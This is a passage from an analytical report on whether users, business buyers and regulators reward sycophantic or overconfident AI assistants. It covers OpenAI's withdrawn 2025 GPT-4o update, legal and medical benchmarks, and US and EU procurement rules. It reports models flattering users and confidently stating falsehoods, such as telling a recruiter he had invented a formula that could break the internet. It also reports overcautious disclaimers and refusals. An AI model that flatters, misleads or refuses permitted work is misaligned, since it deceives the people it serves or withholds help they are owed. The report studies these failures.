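People like an assistant that agrees with them more than one that argues, but not noticeably more than an ordinary assistant, which already agrees a good deal. Cheng and colleagues' live experiment fits this reading. They matched their agreeing AI's endorsement rate to that of leading commercial systems, so they were comparing something like an ordinary assistant with an unusually critical one. Their results suggest that a company could lose customers by making its assistant much more critical, but don't show whether it could gain any by making it more agreeable.

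The stakes may also matter, although none of these experiments changed the stakes while keeping the task the same. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 24 of the 30 decisions could affect what participants earned, so empty encouragement might have cost them money. Someone describing a family quarrel to a researcher's chatbot loses nothing at the time if the advice is bad. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people requested unreliable AI advice a little less often when they had something to lose, and people might also want agreement less in that situation.

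People plausibly want different things from different conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people valued emotional support much more from friends and family than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. A person estimating a tax bill wants information, and validation leaves less room for it in a short reply. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity or self-image, which the decisions in their study mostly were not. But the type of task can't explain the whole pattern, because extra agreement brought little or no benefit over an ordinary assistant in conversations about relationships, public policy and economic decisions.

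Conlon and Schwardmann propose that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. Suppose, for illustration, that users are happiest when 65% of an assistant's arguments support them, and less satisfied the further the share is from that figure in either direction. A neutral assistant, at 50%, would be 15 points away, the baseline chatbot, at 62%, 3 points away, and the more sycophantic one, at 77%, 12 points away. Users would like the baseline best but would still prefer the more sycophantic chatbot to the neutral one. A single preference could therefore produce both Conlon and Schwardmann's result and that of Ibrahim and colleagues.

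Satisfaction might level off at high levels of agreement rather than fall, and the evidence fits this almost as well. The declines that Conlon and Schwardmann measured were very small, and Naveed and Fain found no reliable decline even for a persona that abandoned nearly every right answer under pressure. If satisfaction does fall, customers will punish a company that makes its assistant too agreeable, as OpenAI may have done with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. If it levels off, customers will neither punish nor reward the extra agreement. An experiment that offered people five or six levels of agreement on the same task could show which happens.

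People also differ in how much agreement they want. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most participants chose the agreeing AI, but 45.4% chose one of the other two. Assistants increasingly remember their users, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalisation can increase sycophancy. An assistant could become more agreeable with people who enjoy it and more critical with people who don't, without changing how agreeable it is on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models would not detect this, because every model received the same opening messages and had no information about the person sending them.

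## What usage data have led AI companies to do

AI companies can see whether people use a chatbot again, not just whether they tell researchers they would. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and employees later gave reporters their own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

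The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests many small changes to training separately before combining them. Training combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Staff then run automated tests, try the model themselves and give it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use the new and old versions.

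OpenAI's April update changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of users and the recency of its data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for a flattering reply, while users' ratings add two. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the net score is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points, so training discourages flattery. Suppose three changes each shift another 5 percentage points of weight to the ratings. Any one of them alone leaves the score at −0.25, so engineers who tested them one at a time would see no problem. All three together raise it to +0.05, so training would reward flattery.

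Automated tests of the finished update looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023. Some staff disputed the decision because they didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important yardstick. Engineers had several candidates for the update, and one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test.

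| Point | OpenAI's published accounts | The New York Times investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the A/B test | Seemed to like the update | Preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Staff who tried it | Some thought it felt slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The team responsible for tone thought it too eager to validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees |
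| Cause | Several changes together weakened the main reward signal | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |

The accounts differ most on how clearly staff had identified the problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI put users' approval ahead of a specific objection, not just vague unease. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it in the formal tests.

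The higher return rate is stronger evidence of demand than a satisfaction rating, because it records what people did with a real product. But the employees gave no figure for it, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in its own accounts. HH also differed from the previous version in its memory and data, so flattery may explain only part of the increase.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, released in late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, but the company wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science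 and coding. Vocal users had made OpenAI withdraw the most extreme version, but the milder March version remained the default for months.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that people still rated an agreeing assistant as more helpful over three weeks. A company could measure satisfaction for longer and still reward flattery.

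The episode shows user approval pushing a major product towards flattery, but it is less direct evidence about overconfidence. OpenAI lists validating doubts among the update's faults, along with fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, so the update could make users either less or more certain. In some conversations that spring and summer, though, ChatGPT flattered users by confidently telling them things that were false. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

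### Competition after the rollback

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences before the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article in which people who worked on the model describe the method. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices in training. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LMArena. One person said the approach produced a "'wow' bump" in daily use.

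Approval can therefore rise a good deal without much improvement in measured ability, and the overconfidence argument depends on this being possible. But voters may have liked the model's warmth, formatting or speed, and none of these people attributed its success to more confident answers. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users objected, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Their objections weren't entirely about the new model being less agreeable, since Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who missed GPT-4o as a source of emotional support and others who were annoyed that the change had disrupted their work.

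By early 2026, when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since non-paying users had lost access to it and many people never change the default model. But it also suggests the loudest complaints came from a small minority.

OpenAI's managers still worried about losing users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

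In December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LMArena. In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and safety testing, and OpenAI said it had adjusted training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

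These memos are unusually direct evidence that competition makes a company pay more attention to users' approval, but they don't show that managers wanted more confident answers. The head of product, Fidji Simo, also wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, and a more reliable assistant can justifiably sound more certain.

ChatGPT kept growing after GPT-5 arrived. It had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, more than 800 million late that year and 1.2 billion by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It missed an internal target of one billion by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). These totals can't show whether a more flattering assistant would have grown faster, because OpenAI was also adding features and expanding into new uses throughout the period.

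Competition was also pushing OpenAI towards customers who check its work. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance* reports that OpenAI's leaders urged staff in March to drop side projects in favour of coding and business tools. Programmers often discover faulty code within minutes of running it, whereas someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never learn whether the advice was good.

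The second kind of question is common. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships or other interpersonal problems. Roughly 7% of all conversations were therefore on subjects where experiments have found some of the clearest preferences for an assistant that takes the user's side.

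### Advertising and court filings

An OpenAI subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten conversations or a hundred, and the company has to pay for the computing power the extra ninety use. With advertising, each additional conversation can also bring in revenue, so OpenAI has a stronger reason to keep people talking, or at least to bring them back.

Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI's "code red" delayed its advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI then introduced ads for free users and Go subscribers in February 2026. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, doubts that OpenAI's assurances about keeping ads out of its answers will last, because the company reserved the right to add new formats and objectives.

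Even if ads encourage OpenAI to lengthen conversations, they don't necessarily encourage overconfidence. A confident answer may satisfy a user and end the conversation, while "I'm not sure, but tell me more about the pain" invites another message. Ads should encourage confident answers only if such answers make people return more often. Researchers could test for an effect by asking the same model the same factual questions from accounts with and without ads, then comparing how often the answers contain hedges.

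Lawsuits have attacked OpenAI's pursuit of engagement, but no court has yet tested most of their allegations. In a suit over a user's suicide, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users engaged. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also calls sycophancy a design feature, and relies heavily on published studies, press reports and OpenAI's public statements. By mid-October 2026, at least eight states were suing the company, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

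Internal records would be more informative than these accusations. Attorneys general from 42 states have subpoenaed documents on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Results from the GPT-4o A/B test, for example, could show how much daily returns increased and which users accounted for the increase.

### GPT-5.3 Instant and the missing caveats

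In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model partly because people had complained about its caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promises fewer "unnecessary caveats", refusals and moralising introductions. The examples OpenAI published do not show the company removing honest doubt to please its customers.

In one example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, begins with a long explanation of why it can't help anyone hit a real target at that range, which is a safety disclaimer rather than a hedge. GPT-5.3 Instant leaves this out, asks about the bow, the arrow, the distance and the wind, then works through an example.

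GPT-5.3 Instant did keep the warning about accuracy. GPT-5.2 Instant had explained that the simple formula becomes very wrong at long range because it ignores air resistance. GPT-5.3 Instant calculated a maximum range of 845 metres with the formula, then added that real arrows typically reach only 200 to 350 metres.

Another example was a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant, which had been too cautious about archery, was overconfident here. It named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets without hedging, but that deal was from the previous offseason. Its replacement, GPT-5.3 Instant, gave a better answer, Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers, but used even stronger language, calling it the "clear answer".

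In a third example, about finding love in San Francisco, OpenAI removed the opening reassurance that the user was "not broken", which offered comfort and, again, expressed no doubt about the facts. OpenAI also says that the update reduces "overly declarative phrasing", but its example is "Stop. Take a breath", so the complaint seems to have been about melodrama more than excess certainty. A few examples chosen by the company can't rule out that the update also removed useful hedges elsewhere.

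OpenAI also reported fewer hallucinations, by which it means factual errors in its own tests, not the AA-Omniscience measure.

| Test | Reduction with web use | Reduction without web use |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-stakes subjects, such as medicine, law and finance | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations in which users had flagged a factual error | 22.5% | 9.6% |

These are relative reductions, and the announcement doesn't give the error rates they started from. If the older model made 10 errors in a set of higher-stakes answers, a 26.8% reduction would leave about seven.

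The second test uses customer feedback to find mistakes, which is a better use of it than rewarding flattery. But the test covers only the errors customers notice and flag, so it misses false answers that sound so sure that nobody questions them.

Fewer errors can justify fewer hedges, but they don't guarantee better calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gives 80 of 100 answers without hedging and gets 72 of those right. It hedges the other 20 and gets 10 right, for a total of 18 errors. An update then removes every hedge and cuts the errors to 14. Errors fall by 22%, but an unhedged answer is now right only 86% of the time, down from 90%. A user who relied on unhedged answers and checked hedged ones would be worse off. OpenAI's figures fit this outcome, but they also fit one in which unhedged answers became more reliable.

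### Written rules and launch decisions

In their published rules, described in the first section, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask assistants to acknowledge uncertainty and don't ask for this kind of overconfidence.

Rules like these have limited effect unless a company tests whether its models follow them before launch. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI still released the GPT-4o update because its tests didn't measure sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

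OpenAI also acknowledged, in its second account of the GPT-4o episode, that it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It promised that such problems, along with personality faults, could in future stop a release even when A/B tests looked good. That commitment matters more for overconfidence than the rollback, because it gives staff grounds to overrule users' approval when users haven't noticed that an answer is wrong.

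The measurements that companies publicise still omit much of what users need to know about uncertainty. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.3 Instant count wrong answers, and AA-Omniscience does not account for hedges. With each update, a company could report how often hedged and unhedged answers were right, using the same questions each time. If unhedged answers became less accurate after the company removed caveats, the update would have made the assistant's confidence less trustworthy, even if users liked the result.

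## What business and professional buyers ask for

A hospital, bank or law firm has more reason than a casual user to care whether an assistant's unhedged answers are right. If the assistant misreads a contract, the firm bears the loss. A firm also buys thousands of answers and can test rival products before it signs. Such a customer should notice more errors and punish them more heavily, which makes exaggeration less profitable in the break-even calculation from the first section.

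Testing helps a firm compare assistants only if it uses enough questions. Suppose one assistant is wrong on 5% of questions and another on 10%. A firm that tries each on 20 questions will see about one error from the first and two from the second, a difference that could easily be luck. If it uses 500 questions from old files, where it already knows the answers, it will see about 25 errors and 50, a difference much less likely to be luck.

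### What a wrong answer and an unanswered question cost

The figures in this example are invented. One assistant answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right. Another gets 70 right and five wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 25. Each unanswered question costs a firm $50, because an employee has to look up the answer. The table gives the firm's total cost per 100 questions.

| Cost of one wrong answer | Assistant that guesses | Cautious assistant |
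|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $200 | $4,000 | $2,250 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $3,750 |
| $2,000 | $40,000 | $11,250 |

The assistant that guesses is the better buy if a wrong answer costs the firm less than about $83. If a wrong answer costs $500, the cautious assistant saves the firm $62.50 per question, even though it gives ten fewer right answers per hundred questions. With those costs, an assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

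The saving from a cautious assistant depends on whether employees check the answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs $500 if nobody catches it. If employees check every answer, catch 90% of the errors and spend $50 looking up the right answer for each error they catch, an error costs $95 on average. The cautious assistant's advantage then shrinks from $6,250 per 100 questions to $175, plus the time saved by having 25 fewer answers to check. A firm that already checks every answer therefore has much less reason to pay for a cautious assistant.

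*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the model had to pick that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none of these". The six general language models still picked a holding for 38% to 86% of these passages. Jev, a model built to return a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so for 30%.

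But Jev also declined 26% of the questions that did have a correct answer, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all the passages, these results imply that Jev gave a wrong citation about 18% of the time and Gemini about 19%. Jev needlessly declined another 18%, against Gemini's 3%. A law firm that chose Jev over Gemini would have many more declined questions to handle itself, with almost no reduction in wrong citations.

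Demir got a better result by accepting Gemini's answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. On the passages held back for testing, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir knows of no measurement of that ratio in legal research. If a wrong citation were ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models would be to send more than half of the passages to a person.

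### What buyers say they want

Surveys suggest that business buyers value reliability. In June 2024, the research company NewtonX (2024) asked 240 executives to rank eight criteria for choosing a generative AI tool, and 52.1% put reliability first. NewtonX wondered, though, whether familiar brands influence how executives judge reliability. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* puts 69% of software buyers in a group that wants reliability as well as innovation.

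"Reliability" could mean that the service never goes down, that its answers are usually right, or that it admits when it doesn't know. An assistant that guesses might satisfy the first two. Other surveys use criteria even less related to calibration. When Futurum Group asked 876 decision-makers how they select AI vendors, the leading criteria were AI expertise (52%), data handling and privacy (51%) and price (45%).

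In one survey reported by Supply Chain Dive, nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features, and more than two-thirds would pay extra for AI if vendors could show value or productivity gains. A vendor could use a calculation like the one above to show the value of caution, but buyers may find it easier to measure hours saved than errors avoided.

Market shares are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic gained business customers from OpenAI in early 2026, a few months after its models had the three lowest hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark at its launch. Anthropic's strength in coding is a more obvious explanation for the gain than firms rewarding caution.

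Some sellers evidently think that professional buyers want AI that tells users when it has no answer. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells the medical reference service UpToDate, promotes a video on why clinical AI "has to be built to acknowledge when there isn't an answer". The company would be unlikely to advertise this if it expected hospitals to see it as a defect, though the marketing doesn't show that the product behaves this way.

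### Professional tests that penalise invention

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, created a test in which models do long legal tasks. In a fictional example described by LawSites, a model must review eight important contracts and other documents for a $458 million acquisition, then draft a memorandum. The model must meet all 57 of the task's grading criteria to get any credit.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three AI judges to grade 120 tasks and gives a model no credit for a task if its work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis added this rule because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which work lawyers preferred. That finding is more direct evidence of professional demand than a survey about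 "reliability", although it comes from a company with products to sell.

The table gives results for five models at their highest settings.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
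| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15, so a buyer who looked only at the criteria would have picked it. But it also invented more than any other model in this table, and it scored less than half as much as OpenAI's Astra for Law.

The low scores are partly due to the strict rule that a model must meet every criterion, not just to hallucinations. A model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet them all only about 10% of the time. When Artificial Analysis launched the test without the hallucination check, 13 of 28 models still failed every task.

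The test also gives little reward for abstaining. A model fails the whole task if it leaves out a required point, just as it does if it invents one. At a medium setting, GPT-6.2 Astra produced only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, but it met fewer criteria (90.5%) and scored 8.1%.

A medical test suggests that omissions in AI advice can be dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 variants of 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. Depending on the AI system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of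 cases.

An unanswered medical question can therefore cost far more than the $50 in the invented example if nobody else answers it. But an omission is worse than an abstention. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure whether this patient needs a scan" knows there is a decision to make, while one who reads a fluent plan that doesn't mention a scan may not think of it.

The four clinical tools in the test, which look up medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error. In a separate experiment, 101 doctors wrote better plans with AI assistance, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and scored below many AI systems working alone. They might have left out even more good advice if the AI had hedged it more.

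### What specialised assistants do without evidence

For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded three legal products and ChatGPT on their answers to 200 American legal research questions. Alexi reported on two questions that it couldn't find the documents it needed, and Midpage and ChatGPT each did so on eight, but they still gave some kind of response or explanation. ChatGPT typically stated that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from memory, and graders sometimes gave it partial credit.

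A lawyer could find such a reply useful, because she then knows what to check. But these counts don't show how often each assistant failed to admit that it lacked a source. When they did respond, the legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT 80%. The legal products had a clearer advantage in citing relevant and valid sources, where they scored six points higher on average.

An earlier evaluation, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), was less favourable to specialised products. It found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The tests took place in 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the products appear to have been older versions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a more general problem, which is that researchers evaluate legal AI slowly while the products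 change quickly, and each study covers different tasks.

Sellers can also avoid unfavourable comparisons. Vals AI lets a company withdraw its product before publication, and according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores*, LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from a broader report in February 2025. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* says all the market leaders were missing from the October study. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that lawyers preferred its assistant's work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks from its own test. A law firm can't use that figure to compare the assistant with its rivals, or to tell whether the assistant stops when it lacks evidence.

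*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested general models on medical exam questions after removing either the correct option or the background needed to answer. The models could choose an option saying that no other answer was correct or that there wasn't enough information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose that option in 82 and 80 of 100 cases in the two versions, and gave a confident wrong answer in the rest. The prompt told it that such an option existed, which makes abstaining easier than in an ordinary conversation.

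Instructions made an even bigger difference in *Confident but unsupported*, a study of whether drugs cause liver injury. For drugs with no direct evidence in the researchers' documents, five general models answering from memory abstained only 5% to 33% of the time. When the instructions required them to abstain without such evidence, all five always did. But some of these drugs were already known to harm the liver, so the models might have answered correctly if they had been allowed to.

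### When the buyer is not the user

Hospital managers may buy the assistant that doctors use, and the doctors may prefer something different. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared answers from OpenEvidence, a specialised medical assistant, and three general models, without knowing which tool wrote each answer. The doctors rated OpenEvidence highest on all five measures, including accuracy and quality of sources. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 21.1 points.

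Answer length seems to have influenced these judgements. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. Longer answers may contain more correct detail, but Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length raises people's confidence even when it doesn't improve accuracy. The doctors typically spent about two minutes on each comparison, which leaves little time to check medical claims. OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and sent the surveys to the doctors, although the blind comparison limits how far this could have favoured its product.

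In the focus-group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, health professionals trusted OpenEvidence because it gave citations, and they believed it didn't hallucinate the way ChatGPT does. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that clinical tools deserve more trust than general models. But no assistant is free of errors. Li and Aral found that broken or invented references raised trust as much as real ones, so a professional who doesn't open the citations is no better protected than a casual user.

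Employees may have little reason to check an assistant's answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports on a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. The firm then bears the cost of mistakes it never traces to the assistant, and those mistakes don't hurt the seller when the contract comes up for renewal.

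Purchasing departments may not test the products properly either. In a survey of business users reported by Fortune (2026), a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools, and many described a large number of products with similar messages. Such buyers are likely to rely on headline scores, but the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience does not have the lowest hallucination rate. In the invented example, a firm that compared only the number of right answers would buy the assistant that guesses.

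A firm could also buy an assistant that is more cautious than its staff will tolerate. If the approved assistant declined half of their questions, some employees might ask a consumer chatbot instead, and the firm would lose the protection it had paid for.

### Whether consumers benefit

Developers usually sell the same underlying models to firms and to the public, so if business customers persuade a developer to train a model to make things up less often, everyone who uses it could benefit. On the Harvey test, GPT-6.2 Astra produced almost as few material hallucinations as Astra for Law, OpenAI's separate product for lawyers. But the test's tasks came with documents to work from, and people often ask chatbots questions without supplying any.

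Much of the caution that firms can buy requires no change to the model they share with consumers. In the liver-injury study, changing the instructions took the same five models from rarely abstaining to always abstaining. Demir's second model halved Gemini's wrong citations without any change to Gemini. Vals AI notes that legal products often restrict their searches to their own databases. A developer can offer all of these safeguards to a law firm without changing its consumer app.

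Developers could probably bring such caution to consumer products with little computing power. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to match Jev's probabilities on the legal questions. After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, it picked a wrong holding 31% of the time when no right one was available, compared with 30% for Jev. Developers may still hesitate for commercial reasons, because people rated unexplained abstentions poorly in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

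## What law, liability and government purchasing require

A government, like a hospital or law firm, can require honest uncertainty in its purchase contracts. It can also use liability to make confident mistakes expensive. In the break-even calculation from the first section, L is how much more an adviser loses from a noticed error when it sounded certain instead of tentative. Liability therefore discourages exaggeration only if a confident mistake costs more than a hedged one and the company that trains the assistant bears the cost.

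| Rule | What it asks for | Who enforces it | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing rules | Truthful answers and acknowledged uncertainty | The agency that buys | The vendor |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared in the instructions | National authorities, once the duties start | The provider |
| US medical device law | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Food and Drug Administration | The manufacturer |
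| US bank guidance on models | Testing and an allowance for error | Bank examiners | The bank |
| Sanctions for invented citations | Citations that the lawyer has checked | Judges | The lawyer |
| Claims over a chatbot's false statement | Reasonable care | Courts, when someone sues | The company that runs the chatbot |
| State consumer protection law | No unfair or deceptive conduct | State attorneys general | The developer |

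### Federal purchasing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, mainly to keep what he called "woke" ideology out of the AI that the government buys. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

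This condition clearly covers gaps in the evidence, but less clearly covers gaps in what the model has learned. If good studies disagree about a drug, the model has to acknowledge the disagreement. If someone asks for an obscure official's birthday, a public register may hold complete, reliable information that the model hasn't learned. Inventing a date would break the separate duty to be truthful, but the wording on uncertainty doesn't plainly require the model to answer "I don't know".

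In a memo dated 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must include contract terms on both principles in any later invitation to supply a language model. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report violations. The memo exempts national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it.

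Agencies must ask each vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its test results, user guides, and a way to send feedback. A vendor could supply all four without ever measuring how often the model's confident answers are right. Agencies may, but need not, also ask for the instructions that govern how the model responds to incomplete information, and for honesty or accuracy scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. Those scores would come closer to testing calibration. Hickok (2026) also objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny.

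The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, then wrote its own contract clause. Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies criticised an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that term but keeps the language on uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, and "must acknowledge uncertainty" under the same condition as in the order. This sentence is so badly worded that it literally obliges the contractor, not the model, to acknowledge uncertainty, and it leaves unclear whether reasonable efforts would be enough.

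Under the clause, the government can run automated tests of a model's truthfulness and suspend the model at any time. The contractor must report any change that materially reduces truthfulness within seven days. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor pays for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order that is at most $500,000, so losing future federal business is probably the bigger threat.

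GSA's tests will determine what counts as acknowledging uncertainty. ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract. Vendors could then train their models to pass. This would be useful if the benchmarks penalised both confident errors and needless hedges, but it would achieve almost nothing if they only counted hedges.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a formal rulemaking must still follow. Six weeks is too short to expect a visible change in products. A vendor may also be able to comply by changing the instructions in its government version, leaving the consumer assistant unchanged.

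### Accuracy and information duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates accuracy more directly, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level in the instructions. *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe the system's limits and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy.

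These duties require providers to inform the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but a declared average can hide poor accuracy on hard questions. Suppose a system is right on 99% of easy questions and 59% of hard ones, and nine questions in ten are easy. Its provider can truthfully declare 95% accuracy, even if the system answers the hard questions in the same confident tone. Article 13 also requires, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. A regulator could take this to include how often answers given with 90% confidence are right, but the text doesn't mention calibration.

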